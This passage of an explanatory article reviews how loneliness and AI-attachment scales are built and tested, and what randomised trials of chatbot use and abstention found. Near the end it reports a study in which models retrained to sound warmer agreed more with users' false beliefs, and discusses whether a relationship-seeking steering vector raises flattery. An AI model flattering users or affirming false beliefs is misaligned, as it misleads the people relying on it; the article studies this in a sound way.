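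Random error makes a standardised effect look smaller, because it widens the spread of scores without changing the difference between averages. With a reliability of 0.69, a true effect of 0.10 SD appears as $0.10\sqrt{0.69}$, or 0.083 SD, and a trial needs about 2,270 people per arm instead of 1,570. Averaging four measurements would raise the reliability to about 0.90 if their errors were independent. The errors wouldn't be entirely independent, though, because a person who misreads a question in the first week will probably misread it in the second.

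### When one person's change is more than noise

In 1991 the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published a widely used version of the reliable change index (RCI), which divides a person's change by the typical random error in a difference between two scores:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{SD\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two scores and $r$ is the reliability. If nothing has really changed, the index lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so a value outside that range counts as reliable change.

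Yang and Oshio's four anxiety items use a scale from 1 to 7, and in the main study the average score had an SD of 1.26. With a reliability of 0.69, the denominator of the RCI is $1.26\sqrt{2 \times 0.31}$, or 0.99. Suppose that a user raises every answer by one step, so that their average goes from 2.25 to 3.25. The RCI is 1.00/0.99, or about 1.0, which is well within the range of chance. A reliable change would have to be at least 1.94 points. Because the average of four items moves in quarter-points, the user would have to reach 4.25, for example by raising all four answers by two steps.

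That threshold may be too high because some people's attachment will really have changed during the month between tests, and the calculation treats that change as error. With the pilot study's figure of 0.90, the threshold falls to 1.1 points.

The index can help a therapist judge whether one client has improved, but it is poorly suited to diffuse harm because counting "reliably worse" users brings back a cutoff. Chance alone would put 2.5% of unchanged users in that group. If everyone's attachment anxiety rose by 0.10 SD, the share would be only 3.3%. Averaging works as well here as it does for PHQ-9 scores. With 1,000 users, the random error in the average change is only about 0.03 points.

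### When the same answer means something different

Comparing average scores assumes that equally lonely people give the same answers on average, regardless of their group or when they are asked. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old are equally lonely, and both are asked how often they feel left out. The 20-year-old thinks of parties on social media and answers "often", while the 70-year-old thinks of family dinners and answers "rarely". Their scores differ only because they interpreted the question differently.

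Researchers usually test for invariance in steps. They check first that the items group together in the same way in both groups, then that each item is related to the trait equally strongly in both, and finally that people at the same level of the trait give the same average answer to each item, whichever group they belong to. Comparing group averages requires all three. If only one item fails, researchers can often let that item differ between the groups and use the rest to place both groups on the same scale.

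Scales of attachment to AI need this test before anyone uses them widely. Yang and Oshio's participants were Chinese adults with an average age of 24. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, of which 17 came from China and 20 used college or university students. If British pensioners scored higher on average, they could be more attached to AI, or they could be interpreting the word "affection" differently.

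Chatbots also create an invariance problem over time, because they may change what users mean by closeness. Someone who has spent a year with a companion that replies within seconds and never changes the subject may begin to find old friends distant. Their loneliness score would then rise even though the friends behave as they always did. Psychologists call this change in internal standards a response shift. It is debatable whether this shift counts as harm, since the user really is less satisfied with their friends but has not lost any of them.

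The shift can also hide a loss, because a user who starts to think of the chatbot as a friend may include it when counting friends on the Lubben scale, or may feel that there is now "somebody" to turn to. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the chatbot causes the two groups to read the question differently. Instructions to count only human beings would help, as would factual questions, such as how many meals the user ate with other people last week. Researchers can also ask users at the end of the study to rate how lonely they were at the beginning. If this rating differs from the one they gave at the time, their standard may have changed, or they may be misremembering.

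### Scales of attachment to AI

Measuring dependence is harder than measuring loneliness because there is no old, well-tested questionnaire to use. Researchers have mostly adapted questions about something else.

| Scale | Items and answers | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|---|
| Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), "craving" part | 9 items in the full scale; answers from 1 to 5 in the chatbot version | Dependence on another person |
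| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | 11 items, answers from 1 to 5 | Criteria for internet gaming disorder |
| EHARS | 7 items, answers from 1 to 7 | Scales of attachment to partners and pets |
| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) | 20 items, answers from 1 to 5 | Interviews with 52 emotionally engaged users |

Dagnino and colleagues found other scales adapted from questionnaires about social media, smartphones and computers. One study included seven items from a fast-food addiction scale.

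The ADS-9 shows what can go wrong when choosing a scale to measure mild change. Sirvent-Ruiz, Moral-Jiménez and colleagues (2022) developed it for human relationships in *Concept of Affective Dependence and Validation of an Affective Dependence Scale*. They consider some emotional dependence normal, and call it pathological only if it causes excessive suffering to the person or to those close to them. The scale has two parts, submission and craving, and they describe craving as an imperative need for the other person accompanied by disturbed states of mind. Fang and colleagues used only the craving part and reworded it to refer to a chatbot.

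*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, used the craving items in a similar way, replacing references to romantic partners with references to AI. Five experts rated the new wording for relevance and clarity, and at least four approved each item. Their ratings are a useful check on the wording, but they can't establish that a teenager who agrees with the items is suffering, or that a given score means the same for a chatbot as for a romantic partner.

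EHARS, a scale of attachment to AI, has three items on "attachment avoidance", including "I prefer not to be too close to AI." Keeping one's distance may be a sign of insecurity in a marriage, but it may be good sense with software. A researcher who added avoidance to anxiety to get a total for "insecure attachment" would therefore give cautious users a worse score.

Addiction criteria have a similar weakness. One criterion is tolerance, which means needing more of something to get the same effect. But people may spend more time with a chatbot because it has become better at helping them. Dagnino and colleagues single out an item from a measure of AI dependence, "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Most people could say the same of a search engine. The measure also included items about difficulty in stopping and about ChatGPT being like an intimate friend, so someone who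 finds the software useful, someone who loves it and someone who struggles to stop using it could all get the same score.

Newer scales are designed to describe attachment without assuming that it is bad. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) presents a scale of companionship quality and, to validate it, compares it with measures such as how far users see the companion as having a mind. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, built the HAABI scale from users' descriptions of their relationships with AI and tested it on 673 Chinese users. Its four parts cover the sense that the relationship is real, anxiety about separation, confiding in the AI, and romantic intimacy.

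In Chen and colleagues' data, HAABI scores correlated at 0.54 with EHARS attachment anxiety and at 0.53 with feeling that the AI gave one's life meaning, optimism and other good things. A rise in the score could therefore reflect a growing need for reassurance or growing pleasure, and probably reflects some of both.

The HAABI also has limits for measuring small changes. Users who saw the AI as a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17 out of 5, so the users most likely to become dependent have little room to score higher. Chen and colleagues removed every reverse-scored item because those items formed a separate group, so agreeing with an item always raises the score. People who tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content will therefore look more attached than they are.

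*From Matrix to Reality*, a post on a European Commission forum, proposes another non-clinical scale, the ARDA-20, which gives people a continuous score from 0 to 1 for their ability to tell AI-generated content from reality. A continuous score suits measuring mild change, but the post's reported effects come from 1,600 simulated conversations, which can't establish how people would answer the scale's questions.

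A simpler approach is to measure one sign of attachment. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how sad they felt when conversations ended, on a scale from 0 to 100, and called this separation distress. The 100-point range lets participants report small differences. One question can't distinguish fondness from dependence, though, so it needs to be read alongside others about control and consequences. Kirk and colleagues also recorded whether people chose to say goodbye to the AI, which doesn't rely on self-report.

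### Two scales, one finding

Studies that use several correlated scales can count the same effect more than once. Kirk and colleagues found that their four mental health scales were highly correlated and combined them into two factors. Emotional health covered depression, anxiety and well-being, and social health covered loneliness and social connectedness.

Overlap between scales matters most when a result is due to chance. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, but its users happen to score significantly worse on one scale. They would also score significantly worse about one time in 40 on an unrelated scale, and about one time in three on a scale that correlates at 0.7 with the first. A headline that a chatbot harms both mood and well-being may therefore be based on one unlucky sample.

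Scales meant to measure different things sometimes ask overlapping questions. Dagnino and colleagues describe a study that examined how dependence was related to anxiety about AI, using a dependence scale that already contained items on anxiety about AI. Part of the correlation therefore came from the overlap in the questions.

Combining scales can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. If a chatbot made people feel less lonely but replaced their friends, the improvement in loneliness and the loss of social contact could cancel out on a single factor for social health. The safest course is to name the combined factor as the main outcome before the study begins, and to also report the separate scales without counting each as a new discovery.

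### Is "AI dependence" a distinct trait?

Researchers disagree about whether dependence scales measure a distinct condition. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue against the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They counted at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and research on chatbots has not provided it. They compare the concern to earlier panics about new technology and warn of needless treatment and excessive regulation.

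Others think intensive chatbot use already resembles addiction. *Can ChatGPT be addictive?* (2025), a viewpoint article, points to increased tolerance and conflict with daily priorities. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a University of British Columbia summary of research presented in 2026, reports that some people are developing addictive patterns of use that affect their daily lives. These accounts make it hard to deny that some people have a problem, but they don't show how common the problem is or that a questionnaire can identify the people who have it.

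Researchers who accept that some chatbot use is harmful still disagree about whether the problem is new. Dagnino and colleagues describe one camp that sees it as another form of problematic technology use, like compulsive scrolling, and another that considers chatbots different because they adapt to the user and simulate empathy. They lean towards the second view, pointing out that a gambling machine doesn't respond to a player's bad day and that questions about tolerance and withdrawal would miss a growing preference for AI over people. In their review, four of the six studies that set out to examine emotional dependence measured it with questions about addictive behaviour. Because those studies hardly measured emotional dependence itself, they can't settle whether it is separate from addiction.

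There is some evidence that the new scales measure something distinct. In Yang and Oshio's study, attachment anxiety towards AI correlated at only 0.17 with attachment anxiety towards people, so it isn't just general neediness. It was also unrelated to how often people used AI (−0.03), which suggests that measuring usage would be a poor substitute for asking people about their anxiety. However, the anxiety items were fairly unreliable in that sample, and random error weakens correlations, so the true relationships may be stronger than these figures.

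Chen and colleagues tested whether the HAABI adds anything to existing measures. It explained a further 10% of the variation in how much users felt they flourished through AI, after allowing for EHARS scores, usage and users' opinion of the AI's emotional abilities. But the flourishing questions were also about the effects of talking to the AI, so someone who loves their chatbot would score high on both. When the outcome was the AI's perceived emotional abilities, the HAABI explained less than 1% of additional variation.

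A stronger test would use outcomes that can be measured without asking about AI. Researchers could measure dependence on chatbots, loneliness and general overuse of the internet in the same people, then record their sleep, work and time with friends six months later. If dependence on chatbots predicted those outcomes better than the other two measures alone, it would justify a separate scale.

Dagnino and colleagues want any continuum of problematic use to allow for reliance that benefits people, such as handing routine work to a machine. A questionnaire can do this by reporting separately how fond people are of the chatbot, how upset they would be to lose it, whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and what they have neglected because of it. If only fondness rises, users may simply like the chatbot. A rise in failed attempts to cut down would be a reason to worry even if fondness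 had fallen.

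## Randomised trials that add or remove chatbot use

A well-chosen scale can measure the loneliness of Ruth, the invented user, but it can't show whether a chatbot made her two points lonelier. Randomised trials can show whether chatbots have such effects on groups of people, because chance decides who uses one. If a computer splits 10,000 people at random, the two halves will start out almost equally lonely, busy and likely to be getting divorced, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot.

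Without a comparison group, even a large change is hard to interpret. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. But people tend to join such programmes when they are lonelier than usual, and many would have felt better a few months later without the chatbot.

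Researchers can add chatbot use to people's lives or take it away. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned to ask half of a large sample in France to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for four weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games. At the University of British Columbia, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned new students to a chatbot, a fellow student or a diary. Fang and colleagues compared different kinds of chatbot use in their four-week trial. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to do without AI for two weeks.

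### The smallest effect each trial could find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a trial has a good chance, usually 80%, of finding. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/n}$ SD, and a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

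$$\text{MDE} = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

This is the earlier sample-size formula, solved for the minimum detectable effect. Fréget and colleagues planned to recruit 10,000 people and expected to lose a fifth of them, leaving 4,000 in each group. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 × √(2/4,000), or about 0.06 SD. Guingrich and Graziano randomised 183 people, or about 91 per group, which gives about 0.4 SD. Because of the square root, halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many people.

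| Trial | People in each group compared | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues (as planned) | 4,000 | 0.06 SD | Over 99% |
| Fang and colleagues (voice or text) | 327 | 0.22 SD | 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues (those who finished) | About 250 | 0.25 SD | 20% |
| Li and colleagues | About 99 | 0.40 SD | 11% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | About 91 | 0.41 SD | 10% |

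The table assumes a simple comparison of the groups' final scores. If a chatbot made people 0.10 SD lonelier, a trial with 91 people per group would miss the effect nine times out of ten. When the trial did find a significant effect, the estimate would be roughly three times too large, because a difference has to reach about 0.29 SD to be significant with this sample size.

### Analysing people by the group they were assigned to

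Participants don't always do as they are asked. Suppose a trial randomly assigns Ruth to the chatbot group. In the second week her sister comes to stay, so she feels less lonely and stops talking to the chatbot. If the researchers excluded everyone who stopped, they would lose people like Ruth whose social lives had improved. They would keep similar people in the comparison group, who had no chatbot to stop using. The chatbot would then look worse than it is.

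Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing everyone according to the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Fréget and colleagues chose it as their main analysis. It estimates the effect of asking people to use a chatbot every day.

Comparing participants by assigned group dilutes the effect of actual use. Suppose 60% of the chatbot group have the daily conversations, 10% of the comparison group have them anyway, and the chatbot group ends up 0.05 SD lonelier. The assignment changed the behaviour of only half the participants (60% minus 10%), so the effect on those people would be 0.05/0.5, or 0.10 SD. This correction works only if the assignment affects people solely through their chatbot use. It would be wrong if, for example, a daily reminder to discuss their feelings made people notice that they were lonely.

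Researchers can make a trial more sensitive without recruiting anyone by adjusting for starting scores. Much of the spread in final loneliness scores comes from differences that existed before the trial. Fréget and colleagues planned to remove it with this regression:

$$Y_2 = \alpha + \beta T + \gamma Y_1 + \text{other characteristics} + \text{error}$$

Here $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are a person's starting and final scores, and $T$ is 1 for people assigned to the chatbot and 0 for everyone else, so $\beta$ is the effect of being assigned to it. The other characteristics include age, gender, education and household size. If starting and final scores correlate at $\rho$, adjusting for the starting score multiplies the minimum detectable effect by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If $\rho$ is 0.7, the French trial's minimum detectable effect falls from 0.063 SD to 0.045 SD.

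Subtracting each person's starting score from their final score is less efficient than adjusting for the starting score by regression. When the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, subtraction is no more precise than using the final score alone, because it adds as much random variation from the starting score as it removes. Regression still cuts the variance by a quarter.

### Four weeks of personal conversations in France

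The French trial included 12,365 adults from an online panel, more than planned. Those in the chatbot group were asked to talk to an AI tool of their choice, such as ChatGPT or Le Chat, at least once a day about their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns. The researchers never saw the conversations. According to *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's registry entry, the comparison group continued their usual AI use and privately noted any days when they discussed personal matters with AI.

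Before the trial began, Fréget and colleagues wrote down reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words and make it easier to face friends and family. They might also encourage people to dwell on their worries, or become a convenient substitute for friends and family.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget and colleagues report that the instruction substantially increased people's use of AI for social and emotional purposes. Participants felt lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the comparison group did.

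The abstract gives the direction of each effect, including the increase in loneliness, but not its size. With 6,000 people per group, a difference of about 0.04 SD is statistically significant, so the increase in loneliness could be very small. On the three-item loneliness scale used in the trial, 0.04 SD would be about 0.07 points if the SD were 1.7 points. That is equivalent to one participant in 15 raising a single answer by one step. The true effect may well be larger.

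Because the trial measured many outcomes, some could have worsened by chance. Fréget and colleagues planned for this by sorting the outcomes into three families (well-being, relationships and time spent with others) and applying the Romano–Wolf procedure, which sets a stricter standard for significance the more outcomes a family contains. The procedure also allows for correlation between outcomes, so several measures of the same low mood aren't treated as independent results.

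Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. Wanting to please the researchers or liking the chatbot is unlikely to explain the results, because either would probably have led people to report feeling better. They reported feeling worse, even though they praised the conversations. Some may have reported feeling lonelier because they had read that AI makes people lonely, but that would less easily explain the extra dinners they ate alone.

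A more serious limitation is that the comparison group had no daily task. The chatbot group had to spend time on their feelings and concerns every day for 28 days, which could lower some people's spirits even without an AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. If rumination is the cause, keeping a diary might have had the same effect. The trial also studied people who talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, so its results may not apply to people like Ruth, who talks to hers because she enjoys it.

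### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can study people who already use AI regularly by asking them to stop. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They assigned 306 to abstain for 14 days and 319 for one day. They had both groups abstain to make the expected result less obvious to participants and to keep the comparison group interested.

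A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Of those who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group complied fully, as did 92% of the one-day group. (The account check would not have caught someone using a different assistant on their phone, so the researchers also asked.)

Loneliness fell by 0.099 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That is about one point on Ruth's questionnaire, which has an SD of 10. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

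Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. They could detect a smaller one because they surveyed people five times and compared each person with their own starting score. Even so, any estimate below about 0.09 SD would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the trial would have had about one chance in five of detecting it, and any significant estimate would have overstated it.

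The two-week group also saw more people in person (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD). In daily surveys they reported more social interactions, and the gap between the groups widened as the two weeks went on. Their working hours didn't change noticeably. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change. About 8% said they had asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes.

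An exploratory analysis suggests that more time with people and more satisfying interactions explain part of the fall in loneliness. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the fall itself, because participants were randomly assigned to abstain but not to spend more time with people. Those who were becoming less lonely for some other reason might also have gone out more.

The trial found no significant change in mood or general well-being. Two weeks after the abstention ended, the two-week group's mood was 0.076 SD better than the comparison group's (p = 0.294), which implies a confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22 SD. An improvement in mood as large as the improvement in loneliness is well within that interval, so the trial doesn't show that AI affects loneliness but not mood.

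At the same follow-up, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.164 SD. Participants in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. It is unclear whether the benefit outlasted the abstention or whether participants were still using AI less and the records were too noisy to show it. Only 442 of the original 625 participants answered the follow-up survey.

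Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial is therefore evidence about displacement in a broad sense, such as asking ChatGPT what to cook instead of ringing one's mother, rather than about companionship in particular. People who use a chatbot for comfort might gain more from giving it up, because it takes up more of the time they could spend with others, but they might also gain less, or suffer, because they would lose that comfort.

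Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from abstaining, but they detected no difference by daily hours of use. Account age wasn't randomised, and early adopters may differ from recent ones in many other ways.

### Uneven dropout

In the abstention trial, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Pay is a likely reason, since people could earn an $80 bonus for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day. If the people who dropped out were unusually lonely or cheerful, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

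If the two-week group had dropped out at the one-day group's rate, about 14% of those who finished it would have left. For dropout alone to explain the whole 0.10 SD difference, those extra finishers would need to have improved by about 0.7 SD more than everyone else (0.10/0.136). That is a large gap, but a smaller one could account for part of the effect.

To check whether dropout had skewed their results, Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to remaining participants who resembled those who had left, and got similar estimates. This method corrects for differences the researchers had measured, such as age or starting loneliness, but not for events during the trial, such as a new relationship that led a participant to leave.

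Fréget and colleagues planned a more cautious check called Lee bounds. If one group has more finishers, the researcher removes the surplus from that group's highest scorers, then repeats the analysis removing it from the lowest scorers instead. The two results show how far uneven dropout could have shifted the estimate in either direction. For scores that follow a bell curve, removing 14% from one end shifts the average by about 0.25 SD. With dropout as uneven as in the abstention trial, the bounds would run from a large benefit of abstaining to a moderate harm. Such bounds are very wide because they assume the worst about who left, but they show why keeping dropout even can matter as much as recruiting more people. In their 1,000-person pilot, Fréget and colleagues found no difference in dropout between the groups.

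### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

The trial by Li and colleagues included the comparison that the French trial lacked. It enrolled 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people are short of friends. They were assigned to message a chatbot called Sam, message another randomly chosen first-year student, or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. 404 Media reports that Sam ran on GPT-4o mini and was instructed to listen actively and show empathy, and that students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was a chatbot or a person.

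*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) reports that only the students who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 2% in both the chatbot group and the journal group. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, did reduce negative mood, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners.

Li suggests that people also need a chance to care for someone else, which a chatbot can't offer. This fits the finding that students responded in kind more often when their partner was human. But Metko, who summarised the study for the newsletter BrainPost, notes that the human pairs met in person at the start. They also attended the same university, so the benefit may have come more from gaining a potential friend than from the texting. If this simpler explanation is right, texting a stranger in another country might do much less.

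The similar results for the chatbot and the journal are harder to interpret, because with about 99 students in each group, a difference of 0.28 SD in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The trial does show that an empathetic chatbot isn't close to a substitute for a new acquaintance, at least for students who have just left home.

### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano's trial is the closest of these to ordinary use of a companion product. For 21 days, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika about whatever they liked or playing games such as Wordle and Connections. They submitted time-stamped screenshots as proof and completed the task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The groups did not differ significantly at any point in the three weeks in loneliness, measured on the 20-item UCLA scale, or in social health, which includes a sense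 of belonging.

This null result can't rule out a diffuse harm. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games, and the researchers had decided in advance to analyse only those who finished. The smaller sample raises the minimum detectable effect to about 0.45 SD. If the two groups had ended with the same average loneliness, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.31 to 0.31 SD. That range includes a harm of 0.10 SD, a harm of 0.30 SD and a benefit of 0.10 SD.

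For comparison, if the French trial had kept 8,000 people and found exactly no difference, its interval would have run from −0.04 to 0.04 SD, narrow enough to rule out an effect of 0.10 SD. "No significant effect" therefore means quite different things in the two trials.

Guingrich and Graziano did find one significant difference. After one week and again after two, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Talking to a chatbot may remind people that they would like company, which might be good if they then find some. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers made 18 comparisons between the groups, across five measures and several surveys, and would expect about one significant result by chance alone.

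The trial also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on asking people whether a chatbot has helped them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with others, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. Yet how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their scores on the social health scale. They may have noticed improvements that the scale missed, or they may have overstated Replika's benefits because they liked it.

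### Comparing kinds of chatbot use

All 981 participants in Fang and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT. The researchers split them into nine groups of about 109, one for each combination of interaction mode (text, neutral voice or more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The trial could show whether a voice makes people lonelier than text does, but not whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier, because it had no group without a chatbot.

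In an early version of the paper, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage faded at high levels of use, and personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned condition on loneliness, time with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. With so many conditions, an initial finding can easily disappear when the analysis changes. Comparing eight conditions with a ninth on four outcomes takes 32 tests, and one or two would be significant by chance.

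People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month with worse scores on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is the trial's best-known finding, and it is easy to mistake for an experimental result. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of use, but participants decided how long to spend on it. Some people may have used the chatbot more because they were already lonely, so the finding doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse scores.

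### Relief after a single conversation

The most encouraging results come from much shorter experiments. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, an account of a seminar by De Freitas, adds that it worked better than other common technological remedies, and that people underestimated beforehand how much it would help. Knowledge at Wharton describes 15-minute sessions in which the researchers compared an empathetic chatbot with a merely helpful one and a useless one. In another study, participants returned every day for a week and the conversations kept relieving their loneliness.

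These findings are compatible with the French ones because De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt around the time of a conversation, whereas Fréget and colleagues compared people's lives after a month. If a nightly chat made someone 0.5 SD less lonely for one hour, the benefit averaged over 16 waking hours would be about 0.03 SD. If the chat also made the person slightly less likely to accept an invitation, the loss could soon exceed that benefit.

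In the student trial, talking to Sam improved students' mood but did not make them less lonely two weeks later. A company that judged Sam by how people felt at the end of a conversation would have considered it a success.

One longer study found a lasting benefit. According to PsyPost, among 120 very lonely students, those who used Replika were less lonely than the others after one, three and five months. If the researchers split the students evenly between two groups, only a difference of about 0.36 SD or more would have been significant. An effect that large may be real, since very lonely people have the most to gain and the least time with friends to give up. But a small study finds a significant effect only when the true effect is large or chance inflated the estimate, and one study can't show which of these happened.

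### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what chatbot use was compared with. Guingrich and Graziano's trial compared ten minutes of Replika with ten minutes of Wordle, and neither activity involves another person. In the French trial, chatbot use replaced whatever people would otherwise have done, which sometimes included spending time with others. Using a chatbot could easily be no worse than playing a word game and still be worse than what people usually do.

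The five trials in the table also varied in length, but none kept people using or avoiding a chatbot for longer than 28 days. Two weeks may be too short for a friendship to lapse. A year-long survey can follow people for longer, but researchers can't use it to control who uses a chatbot. The month-long UK trial of relationship-seeking AI randomised people to versions of the AI that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship.

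The trials also differed in what people used the chatbots for. The French participants talked about their feelings, while most of the American ChatGPT users were getting work done. More AI use went with more loneliness in both trials, though probably by different routes. Displacement could explain both results, but rumination is unlikely to explain the American one, because few people in that trial had been discussing their problems with ChatGPT.

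Sample size accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. The trial with thousands of people per group found harm, while the trial with fewer than a hundred per group found nothing significant. This is roughly the pattern to expect if a chatbot made people 0.10 SD lonelier in every setting, but also if daily personal conversations were harmful and casual chats with Replika were not. Counting the trials that did and didn't find harm can't distinguish these explanations, because each small trial would probably be counted as "no effect" either way.

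All of these trials relied on volunteers, and most of what they measured was self-reported, including the number of dinners eaten alone. Payment may also have changed how participants behaved. Guingrich and Graziano paid them $110 for completing the study, plus bonuses of up to $10 a week for using Replika or playing games every day. Someone who talks to Replika for a bonus may stay less attached to it than someone who opens the app because they can't sleep. The trial could therefore have missed a harm that requires attachment, as could any trial that recruits people who don't particularly want a companion.

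Researchers could run a more direct test by recruiting people who already use a chatbot for company and asking half of them to replace it with a diary for a month. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD would require about 1,570 people in each group, or about 800 if starting and final scores correlated at 0.7. The researchers would have to watch for distress, because some participants would be losing their main source of comfort. Recruitment would also be difficult. Zhao and colleagues could enrol only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the users most attached to a companion are probably the least likely to accept such an offer.

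## How effects change with dose and repeated exposure

Daily personal conversations in the French trial left people lonelier, but that result can't show whether half as many conversations would have done half as much harm. The effect might rise steadily with use, begin only above some level, or peak in the middle. To tell these apart, researchers need a dose-response curve, which plots an outcome against the strength or amount of an exposure.

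With chatbots, the dose can be time spent chatting or how friendly the chatbot is. In a month-long experiment, Kirk and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied friendliness over five levels and kept time spent chatting roughly equal for everyone.

### Turning friendliness up and down

The AI in the experiment was Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can download and alter. Such a model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

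$$A' = A + \lambda v$$

Here $A$ is the original list, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged. A positive dose makes it more relationship-seeking, or more like someone trying to form a bond, and a negative dose makes it more like a tool.

Researchers can find a vector for a trait by comparing a model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it doesn't (The Decoder, *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*). Kirk and colleagues used a more elaborate method. They assembled 15,896 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then adjusted a vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more probable.

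Written instructions such as "be warmer" give less control than changing $\lambda$. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, one unit of $\lambda$ raised Llama's score by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in written instructions raised GPT-4o's score by 0.78 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated versions of Llama with $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5. The replies showed signs of getting worse at the extremes, so the researchers chose values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

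A steering vector that sets the dose of relationship-seeking precisely may also change other traits. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Retraining and steering are different methods, but a relationship-seeking vector could also increase flattery. If people grew attached to a chatbot at a high dose, they might be responding to the affection or to being told they were right. Kirk and colleagues checked that the steered replies stayed coherent, but coherent replies can still be flattering.

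### Four weeks at five doses

In the repeated-exposure study, 2,028 people were asked to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (their own emotional life or UK policy), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of those who started, 1,820 (91%) finished, and dropout was similar across the groups. Another 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey five weeks later.

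The table gives the main results of the month-long study, in points on 0–100 scales. The first column of results compares the average for the two positive doses with the average for the two negative ones.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political conversations |
|---|---|---|
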